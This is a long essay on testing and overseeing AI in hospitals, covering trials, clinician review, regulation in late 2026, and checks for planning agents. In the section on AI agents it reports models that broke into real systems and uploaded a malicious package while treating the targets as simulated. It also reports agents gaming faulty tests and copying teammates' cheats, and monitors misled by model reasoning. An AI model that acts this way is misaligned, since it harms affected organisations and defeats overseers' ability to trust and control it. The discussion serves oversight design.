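The same design would have helped the Bradford evaluation, which the pandemic ruined. If ten hospitals had opened command centres in random order over two years, the pandemic would have arrived when only some of them had one.

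Randomising can take little extra work once the software is in place. Corbin and colleagues built their system so that it can show or withhold predictions at random, though they used this only for the silent trial. They also point out that randomising can help with monitoring. If doctors follow a model's advice to skip blood tests with predictable results, the hospital never learns those results and can then judge the model only on the difficult cases. Showing the advice to only a random share of doctors keeps some of the easy cases in the data.

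The harder requirement to meet is the number of patients. A trial needs about 35,000 admissions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.6% of admissions, and more if it randomises whole wards. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need 35 years to reach that number, while a hundred such hospitals together would need a little over four months. Small hospitals can therefore realistically either join a shared trial or rely on one done elsewhere on similar patients, with a local check that the model's scores perform as they did in the trial.

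### Human review

Experiments in which researchers deliberately showed clinicians wrong predictions suggest that leaving the final decision to a clinician is weak protection against an algorithm's errors. Hospitals often cite this safeguard when people raise worries about an algorithm.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked what was causing it. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a model with a built-in bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased model,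 the image highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have revealed the fault. Clinicians who saw it were only 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that could have been chance.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside a suggestion that they believed came from AI. The least experienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Both experiments used images and written cases, with no patient to examine, so they may overstate how often a nurse would defer at the bedside, where Adam Hart, for example, could see a dialysis catheter.

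By contrast, clinicians often overruled an AI in real decisions outside hospital operations. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, is piloting AI for prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore reversed 58% of the cases that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38).

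These reviewers may have done better because checking the software was their whole job, while a doctor who glances at a score also has a patient to treat. They may also have received documents that the AI lacked. If they never saw the 62% that the AI approved, they could not have found any mistakes there. Sepsis alerts have the same gap, since clinicians check the patients the model flags but get no prompt to check the others.

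Review is the one check that every hospital already does, since staff spend time on each alert. Small hospitals can do it as well as large ones, except at night, when there may be no second clinician to ask. Review would be more useful if hospitals recorded the results. A log of overrides, with a short reason for each, takes little effort to keep and shows whether staff ever disagree with the software. An override rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking. To find out which, a hospital can ask clinicians to record their own judgement on a small sample of patients before they see the score.

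### Incident reports

Incident reporting reveals a software failure only if someone recognises that software played a part. When a patient dies of sepsis that a model failed to flag, staff will probably report a late diagnosis, if they report anything.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the main American database of medical device problems. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices in about six years of reports to the database. Around 16% involved harm. Only 7% of the problems came from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. The database covers medical devices, so it offers no obvious way to report a bad roster or a biased care programme.

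The AI Incident Database accepts reports on any kind of system and has an entry on Stanford's vaccine formula. It relies largely on press reports, so it records failures somebody has already found. Reports are still worth collecting, since filing one takes minutes and Michigan learned of its alert surge from a nurse's complaint. A small hospital may get too few reports about one product to see a pattern, so its reports have to reach someone who also sees other hospitals' reports.

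### What the rules require in late 2026

#### Labels for predictive tools

Health record software in the United States can earn federal certification, and Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule* says that certified systems support care at more than 96% of hospitals. According to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), a new requirement gave developers until the end of 2024 to provide users with 31 facts about any predictive tool included in their certified systems. These facts, known as a model card, include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

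ONC has now abolished both duties. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old requirements still apply in early December. ONC proposed cutting 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and eventually cut 14. It dropped many of the other proposed cuts but still removed the label requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that developers will no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor drift.

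Nonalgorithmic sets out ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the labels, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the labels were for the committees that buy and oversee software rather than for clinicians.

ONC is right that labeling an algorithm does not test it. A label on Epic's first sepsis model would presumably have repeated the company's own accuracy figures. But if the label had also explained how Epic validated the model, buyers could have learned that no independent group had validated it. A hospital too small to run its own tests may get no other warning. The rural hospitals' association NRHA told ONC that it had supported the earlier rule partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent.

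#### Medical device law

The FDA can fill the gap only where the law counts software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes from that category software for the "administrative support of a health care facility". Its examples include appointment schedules, admissions, and the analysis of past insurance claims to predict future use of care. The last of these closely describes the care-programme score.

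The Act also excludes some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its advice. FDA guidance from 2022 classed software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, as a device. The agency revised its guidance in January 2026, relaxing its policy on some tools that recommend a single course of action. The FDA authorised an AI sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024, but Epic's model had spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools built into health records still fall outside that review.

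The rule against discrimination requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find patient-care tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The care-programme score, the best-documented case of racial bias in the field, did not use race as an input, so a hospital that searched for tools by their inputs could have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the score.

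#### Accreditation

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in September 2025. It recommends local testing, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events. It covers administrative and operational tools as well as clinical ones, which gives it the widest scope of any American document discussed here. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it.

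#### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. It also lists some software that public authorities use to decide who may receive health services, and some that employers use to allocate work according to personal traits. AI in medical devices that need outside certification is also high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. These rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone that date to December 2027.

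Britain regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Separately, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 requires hospitals to assess the hazards of health software before they use it, name a clinician responsible for its safety and keep a log of risks. The standard applies whether or not the software uses AI, which matters because Bradford's screens and Stanford's formula both ran on fixed rules.

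The next table shows how today's rules would apply to the earlier cases if each system were new. No regulator has ruled on these questions, and some of the answers are debatable.

| Case | FDA device review | ONC's labels, until 28 December | EU AI Act, if used there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model | Probably, as an alarm for a life-threatening condition | Yes | Probably, as a medical device |
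| Pennsylvania mortality model | Unclear | No, if the hospital supplied it | Unclear |
| Care-programme cost score | No | Only if the record vendor supplied it | Possibly, if a public authority used it |
| Stanford's vaccine formula | No | No, because it learned nothing from data | No, for the same reason |
| Chicago length-of-stay model | Probably not | No, because the hospital built it | Unclear |
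| Bradford command centre | Probably not | No | Probably not, though the NHS standard applies |
| HCA's Timpani | No | No | Possibly, as software that allocates work |

American rules thus apply most easily to the sepsis alerts and hardly at all to the rosters, queues and bed displays. Hospitals can use contracts to replace some of what ONC has removed, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 facts in purchase agreements and again with every update. A chain with 100 hospitals can probably insist on this, but an independent hospital with 25 beds has little leverage over Epic. It would do better to buy jointly with others or copy terms a larger system has already negotiated.

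## Which checks still work when software plans and acts

Most hospital software gives staff a number, a warning or a draft schedule and leaves the next step to them. A planner is software that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal and may carry them out. Of the systems described so far, Timpani comes closest to a planner because it fills weeks of shifts at once, but people can still change the schedule before nurses work it.

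### From a forecast to a plan

Suppose an emergency department with 40 spaces has 52 patients at 18:00, and 14 of them are waiting for a bed on a ward. A forecasting system tells the bed manager to expect nine more admissions by midnight, and she decides what to do. A planner whose goal is to reduce waits of more than four hours might do all of this without her:

| Time | Action | Effect that evening | Effect the next day |
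|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Moves six patients to empty surgical beds | Frees six spaces in the emergency department | Six people due for surgery have no bed |
| 18:05 | Calls in two nurses from tomorrow's day shift | Covers the six extra patients | The day shift is two nurses short |
| 18:10 | Moves minor injuries up the queue | More people leave within four hours | People with complicated problems arrive on the wards later |

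A sensible bed manager might take any one of these steps, but together they leave the hospital with operations to cancel and too few nurses, and the planner's next plan has to start from there. A wrong forecast can mislead the bed manager, but someone still has to act on it before an operation is cancelled.

An alert either fires or doesn't, and the patient either has the condition or doesn't, so an evaluator can sort the results into a two-by-two table. Bed assignments have far more possible outcomes. If each of ten patients can stay put or move to one of four wards, there are 5^10 possible arrangements, or nearly ten million, not counting decisions about calling a nurse or changing the queue. Two good bed managers may choose different arrangements, and nobody can mark either choice wrong the way they can a sepsis prediction.

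Software may also act faster than a person can check. Bradford's screens update about every three minutes. A planner that took one action per update would take about 20 an hour. Someone who needed five minutes to check each action would need about 100 minutes to check each hour's actions.

The planner's behaviour also depends on how the hospital measures success. Suppose the hospital tracks the share of patients treated within four hours. One patient has waited three hours and 50 minutes with a sprained wrist, and another has waited four hours and ten minutes with chest pain. Only treating the wrist next would improve that figure, because the patient with chest pain already counts as late. Managers under pressure are tempted to put such patients first too, but a planner could do it every few minutes, all night, unless its goal also includes how ill patients are.

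### What hospitals run in late 2026

Mount Sinai's cardiac catheterisation lab has used an agent called Sofiya since 2025 to phone patients before procedures, give them instructions and answer their questions. The lab's director told Scientific American that Sofiya saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or roughly nine hours a week. A nurse at the hospital testified that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. If the director's total doesn't account for that checking time, the saving is smaller.

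Oracle, which sells health record software, also has an agent in use that drafts doctors' notes, proposes follow-up laboratory tests and writes discharge summaries. Nurses in the United States have been able to use it since September to search charts by voice and produce summaries, according to Hughes (2026), in *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*. None of those tasks moves a patient or changes a roster. GE HealthCare's newest product for bed managers predicts bottlenecks up to 72 hours ahead for two American health systems, Duke Health and Queen's, according to Pennic (2026), in *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations*.

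Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, has begun a 15-month programme to test AI agents. *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that the hospital is starting with administrative work, such as matching suppliers' statements to invoices, and will run the agents alongside the existing manual process.

The rest is mostly announcements:

- Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026) launched five applications in November for work such as sorting referrals, summarising records and investigating safety events.
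- HonorHealth, an American hospital system, has agreed to help develop "AI teammates" that would work inside its health record, according to Pennic (2026), in *How HonorHealth Embeds Qventus AI Teammates to Automate EHR Workflows*.
- Vitalize, a start-up, raised $31 million in October for software that automates staffing and manages capacity. This is the nearest of the group to the planner in the example, and Landi (2026), in *Vitalize secures $31M to scale AI-powered operating system for hospital staffing*, reports that the company likens it to air traffic control.
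- Epic plans an "Agent Factory" for 2027 that would let health systems build their own agents without writing code, according to Cross (2026), in *Scale AI Launches Five On-Premises Hospital AI Agents*.

None of these accounts describes software that moves patients, calls in staff and reorders a queue without a person's approval. Some of the advertised benefits also need careful interpretation. *Ambience Healthcare Launches Care Orchestration Suite to Lift Case Mix Index* (Pennic, 2026) describes a set of tools, including one for judging whether patients are ready to leave. The main result it reports is a 6.5% rise in one health system's case mix index, which measures how complicated a hospital's patients are according to its billing codes. More thorough notes can raise that index and the hospital's income even if no patient goes home sooner.

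### Recommending a treatment

The closest clinical research to planning software is on models that recommend treatments for deteriorating patients. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict which of ten treatments, such as antibiotics, fluids or a transfusion, a patient needed when an early warning score first rose too high. The models learned from doctors who had read the patients' charts and recorded which treatments would be lifesaving, rather than from what staff had done. The researchers also excluded past treatments from the inputs, which avoids the leakage that inflated the measured accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model.

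The researchers trained the models on 1,858 patients from three health systems and tested them on 622 from a fourth. Averaged across types of model, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 for drugs that prevent clots to 0.87 for drugs that correct an abnormal heart rhythm, and was 0.72 for fluids. The inputs were demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, so they would not have included the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw in Nevada, although blood tests might have shown signs of kidney failure.

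How much such recommendations would add depends on the treatment. Two-thirds of the test patients who needed antibiotics or similar drugs had already received them in the 48 hours before the score rose. Only 8% of those who needed drugs to support blood pressure had already received them, but the AUROC for that treatment was just 0.67. Transfusions look more promising, since only 30% of the patients who needed one had already received it and the AUROC was 0.82.

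Doctors had reviewed 3,995 high-scoring stays and judged 38% of them to be false alarms. Pulick and colleagues left the false-alarm patients out of both training and testing. In live use the software would make recommendations for such patients too, and some would get drugs they didn't need. The models also recommend only one step, and don't predict how a patient will respond to fluids or what to do an hour later. Nobody has yet tested whether patients do better when doctors see the recommendations.

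### Why past records say little about a new plan

A hospital can check a prediction against what happened. Checking a plan is harder because staff usually did something else, so the hospital needs to know what would have happened if they had followed the plan.

Suppose a planner proposes ten steps for a busy evening, and at each step there is a 50% chance that staff did the same thing. Three years of records cover about 1,100 evenings. Staff would have taken the planner's first step on about 550 of them, its first five steps on about 34, and all ten on about one.

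Statisticians can give extra weight to the evenings that match. In a method called importance sampling, the weight is:

weight of an evening = (p₁ ÷ q₁) × (p₂ ÷ q₂) × … × (p₁₀ ÷ q₁₀)

Here p is the probability that the planner would take the recorded step, and q is the probability that staff would. If the planner always follows its plan, p is 1 for a matching step and 0 for any other, so the one matching evening gets a weight of 2^10, or 1,024, and the others get 0. The evaluation of the planner then depends on how that evening happened to go. If the plan includes a step that staff never take, no evening matches.

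Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a second model to predict how the plan would turn out. It can combine parts of different evenings, but where the records contain nothing similar, its predictions are guesses. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the general point that any such estimate is only as reliable as the records' coverage of the situations and decisions the software might encounter.

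Software that learns a sequence of treatment decisions from old records is rarely tested on anything else. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of such software in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. Forty-five judged it only on old records, two used a simulator, and three tested it prospectively in people.

#### A flaw in sepsis treatment models

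Most research of this kind on sepsis groups each patient's record into four-hour blocks. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours using the same method and found that the results depended on the length. This is worrying because researchers choose the length for their own convenience, and it has nothing to do with the patient.

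Frost and colleagues show how grouping patient data into blocks of time can mislead. Suppose a patient's blood sugar jumps at 9:10 and a nurse raises the insulin at 9:20. A common way of preparing the data pairs each decision with measurements from the previous block, so the jump seems to come after the extra insulin instead of causing it. In real intensive care records, this reversal affected more than 70% of such pairs of measurements and decisions that fell within one block.

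The researchers then trained three kinds of software on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes and let each kind control the patients' insulin. Software trained on four-hour blocks always did worse than the decisions it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than software trained on the original timings. The standard test on old records didn't reveal this, because it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the software achieved. On data with the original timings, the same test was reasonably accurate, so old records can be useful if researchers don't distort them and the software stays close to what staff already do.

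These results come from a simulator with randomly timed decisions, and real wards may behave differently. But Frost and colleagues also suspect that one mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation where further mistakes are more likely, a problem that would affect any planner. Over two hours, software that decides every ten minutes has twelve chances to go wrong, while software that decides every two hours has one.

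A test may also reward the wrong behavior. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), a medical informatics conference paper, argues that the usual measures check whether software imitates doctors' past decisions. These measures can miss a model that lowers the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure while rising lactate shows the patient is getting worse.

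### Two findings about AI agents

Many of the new agents use large language models, which can reason in words about their task. Two findings from autumn 2026 affect how much a hospital can trust tests of these agents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers reran the case with clearer signs that the targets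 were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

This is weak evidence about a bed planner. The models had orders to attack a target and were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. In a simulated replica, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The case does raise a doubt about testing that applies to hospitals. A hospital will probably try a planner on invented patients before real ones. If the software behaves differently when it classifies its surroundings as simulated, a good result on invented patients is less reassuring. This doubt doesn't apply to planners that follow fixed rules.

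The other finding concerns agents that share their work. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. (This is not the Vaid who simulated retraining at Mount Sinai.) The agents wrote programs, and each program had one faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In one comparison, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, versus 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated.

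The setting was narrow, since all the tasks were programming problems and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models differed, and one never cheated. Cheating also spread far less when a new agent took over with only written notes from the last one.

A hospital could still create similar conditions. Suppose a discharge agent has to clear ten beds by noon, but only six patients are well enough to leave. If an automatic check looks only for a completed form, the agent can meet the target by completing forms for four patients who are not well enough. A second agent that reads the shared record could then copy the method. Nobody has shown this happening in a hospital, but the possibility is a good reason to avoid giving agents targets they cannot meet honestly, and to test agents together when they will work together.

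### Which checks carry over

| Check | Verdict for a planner | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Carries over with changes | Testers need a simulated hospital as well as old records |
| Silent trial | Breaks after the first step | Nobody carries out the plan, so its later situations never arise |
| Hold-out group | Carries over with changes | Patients compete for the same beds, so hospitals must randomise weeks or sites |
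| Monitoring | Carries over with changes | Hospitals must track side effects as well as the planner's target |
| Staff override | Breaks unless the planner has to wait | The planner can act faster than staff can check |
| Retained records | Carries over | Investigators can rerun a decision with different evidence |
| Switching off | Carries over with changes | Stopping the software leaves its plan half finished |

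Independent testers can compare a planner's forecasts with old records, as researchers did with Epic's sepsis scores. To test the plan itself, they need a simulated hospital that responds to each of the planner's actions. They would first have to check the simulator, for example by entering last January's arrivals and the staff's actual decisions and seeing whether it reproduces last January's queue. Even a simulator that passes may be wrong about a surgical ward with six extra patients and two missing nurses if that has rarely happened. Testers should also add errors to the data, such as an occupied bed listed as empty. If hospitals build their own agents with tools like Epic's, a test at one hospital will be less informative about the software at another.

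A silent trial is a good test of the planner's first step, but it doesn't test the steps that would follow. At 18:00 the planner proposes moving six patients to surgical beds, and an experienced bed manager judges the proposal. Nobody moves the patients, so at 18:03 the planner gets data from an unchanged hospital and proposes another first step. At 20 proposals an hour, a month produces about 14,400 first steps and no second steps, so the trial never shows the ward that would be short-staffed the next morning.

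A high approval rate for first steps can therefore mislead. Even if the bed manager approves 95% of them and later steps are just as good, a 20-step plan has only a 36% chance of containing no bad step (0.95^20). The approval rate could well be lower in situations the planner itself has created. Great Ormond Street's invoices don't have this problem, because matching one invoice doesn't change the next. For bed moves, a hospital would have to follow the silent trial with a period in which staff carry out approved proposals a few at a time and record the results of each.

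Hold-out groups fail if a hospital randomises patients who compete for the same beds. Suppose two patients need a bed, and one becomes free after an hour and another after three. Without a planner, the order is random, and each patient waits two hours on average. If the planner works for only one of them and always gets her the earlier bed, she waits one hour and the other, who is in the hold-out group, waits three. The comparison suggests that the planner saves two hours, but the average wait is still two hours.

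A hospital could instead switch the planner on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Changes the planner makes to the surgical schedule on Sunday can cancel Monday's operations, so evaluators would need to exclude the first days of each week. This design would give only 52 noisy data points a year. A chain of hospitals could do better by introducing the planner at its sites in random order. The ethical objection to withholding a useful tool is weaker here because no planner of this kind has yet been shown to help.

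Monitoring has to cover what the planner's goal leaves out. If the goal is shorter emergency waits, the hospital should also track cancelled operations, next-day staffing, readmissions and deaths. Checks on incoming data become more urgent because a planner could send a patient to a bed wrongly shown as empty. At Bradford, that error meant someone had to make a phone call. The software also needs hard limits that stop it automatically, such as a maximum number of transfers per hour, because a person may not look at a monitoring chart for hours.

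A second AI system could help monitor the planner, but it shouldn't rely on the planner's stated reasoning. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that compares the planner's actions with the ward's actual state would be harder to mislead.

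Human override works only when staff have time to check the software's actions. Clinicians already follow many wrong suggestions when they have time to think, and nobody can properly check 20 actions an hour on top of other work. A hospital could let planning software reorder cleaning jobs freely but require a named person's approval before it transfers a patient, calls in a nurse or lowers anyone's priority. That person should know the ward, and nurses say Timpani's central appeals team lacks this knowledge.

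Refusing one step can also spoil the others. If the two nurses decline to come in after the six patients have moved, the surgical ward has more patients but no extra staff. The planner should therefore confirm the nurses before moving anyone, and make a new plan after each refusal.

Record-keeping is the check that carries over best to software that plans and acts. The hospital needs to keep the data the planner had at each step, the action it took, who approved it and which version of the software was running. It should also keep the planner's written reasons, but they aren't enough. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated, and later said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. It learned more by rerunning the models from chosen points with the evidence changed. Investigators can't do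 that with a human bed manager, but with full records a hospital could rerun the planner's 18:00 decision with the surgical list included and find out whether the planner would still have filled those beds.

Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts without leaving anything unfinished. If a hospital stopped the planner at 18:03, the six patients would have moved but nobody would have called the nurses. A usable off switch therefore has to produce a list of what the planner has done, any commitments it has made and what is still outstanding. The hospital also needs staff who can take over. After a year of automatic bed allocation, some of them may be out of practice, so the hospital would need to have them allocate beds by hand on some shifts, much as it practises for a computer failure.

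### Failures that better software might prevent

More capable software could also fix some of the faults in the older systems, several of which arose because the software used very little of the information the hospital had. The autoimmune disease alert stopped working because it could not read results in scanned PDFs, which current language models often can. Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in ordinary language, and one physician told the hospital that it had found buried information that helped a team diagnose a cancer patient. A sepsis alert that could search the record this way might have flagged the dialysis before the charge nurse asked for fluids.

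Alerts could also include reasons. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, told Scientific American that people won't use a tool they can't understand, and the magazine argues that a tool should show the signals behind a recommendation as well as a score. Xinhua's *AI新方法或有助优化败血症急诊救治流程* (2026) describes a King's College London method that does something similar for whole visits. It slightly alters a sepsis patient's path through triage, blood tests and the first meeting with a doctor, then finds which changes affect a model's prediction. Its explanations were more stable and concise than those from other methods, but this modest result doesn't show that patients are treated sooner. In the experiment with biased diagnoses, showing clinicians an explanation barely helped them spot the bias.

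Planning software could help hospitals manage beds. Someone watching only the emergency queue may not notice that a growing number of patients are waiting for rehabilitation. Software that counts every queue could reject moves that only shift the wait from one queue to another.

Some models may also be good at reporting faults instead of working around them. In Sumer Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. A hospital could test whether this holds for its own data by copying old records, planting errors such as a renamed lactate field or a discharge date that has already passed, and counting how many the software reports. It should also count the false reports, since someone will have to check them.
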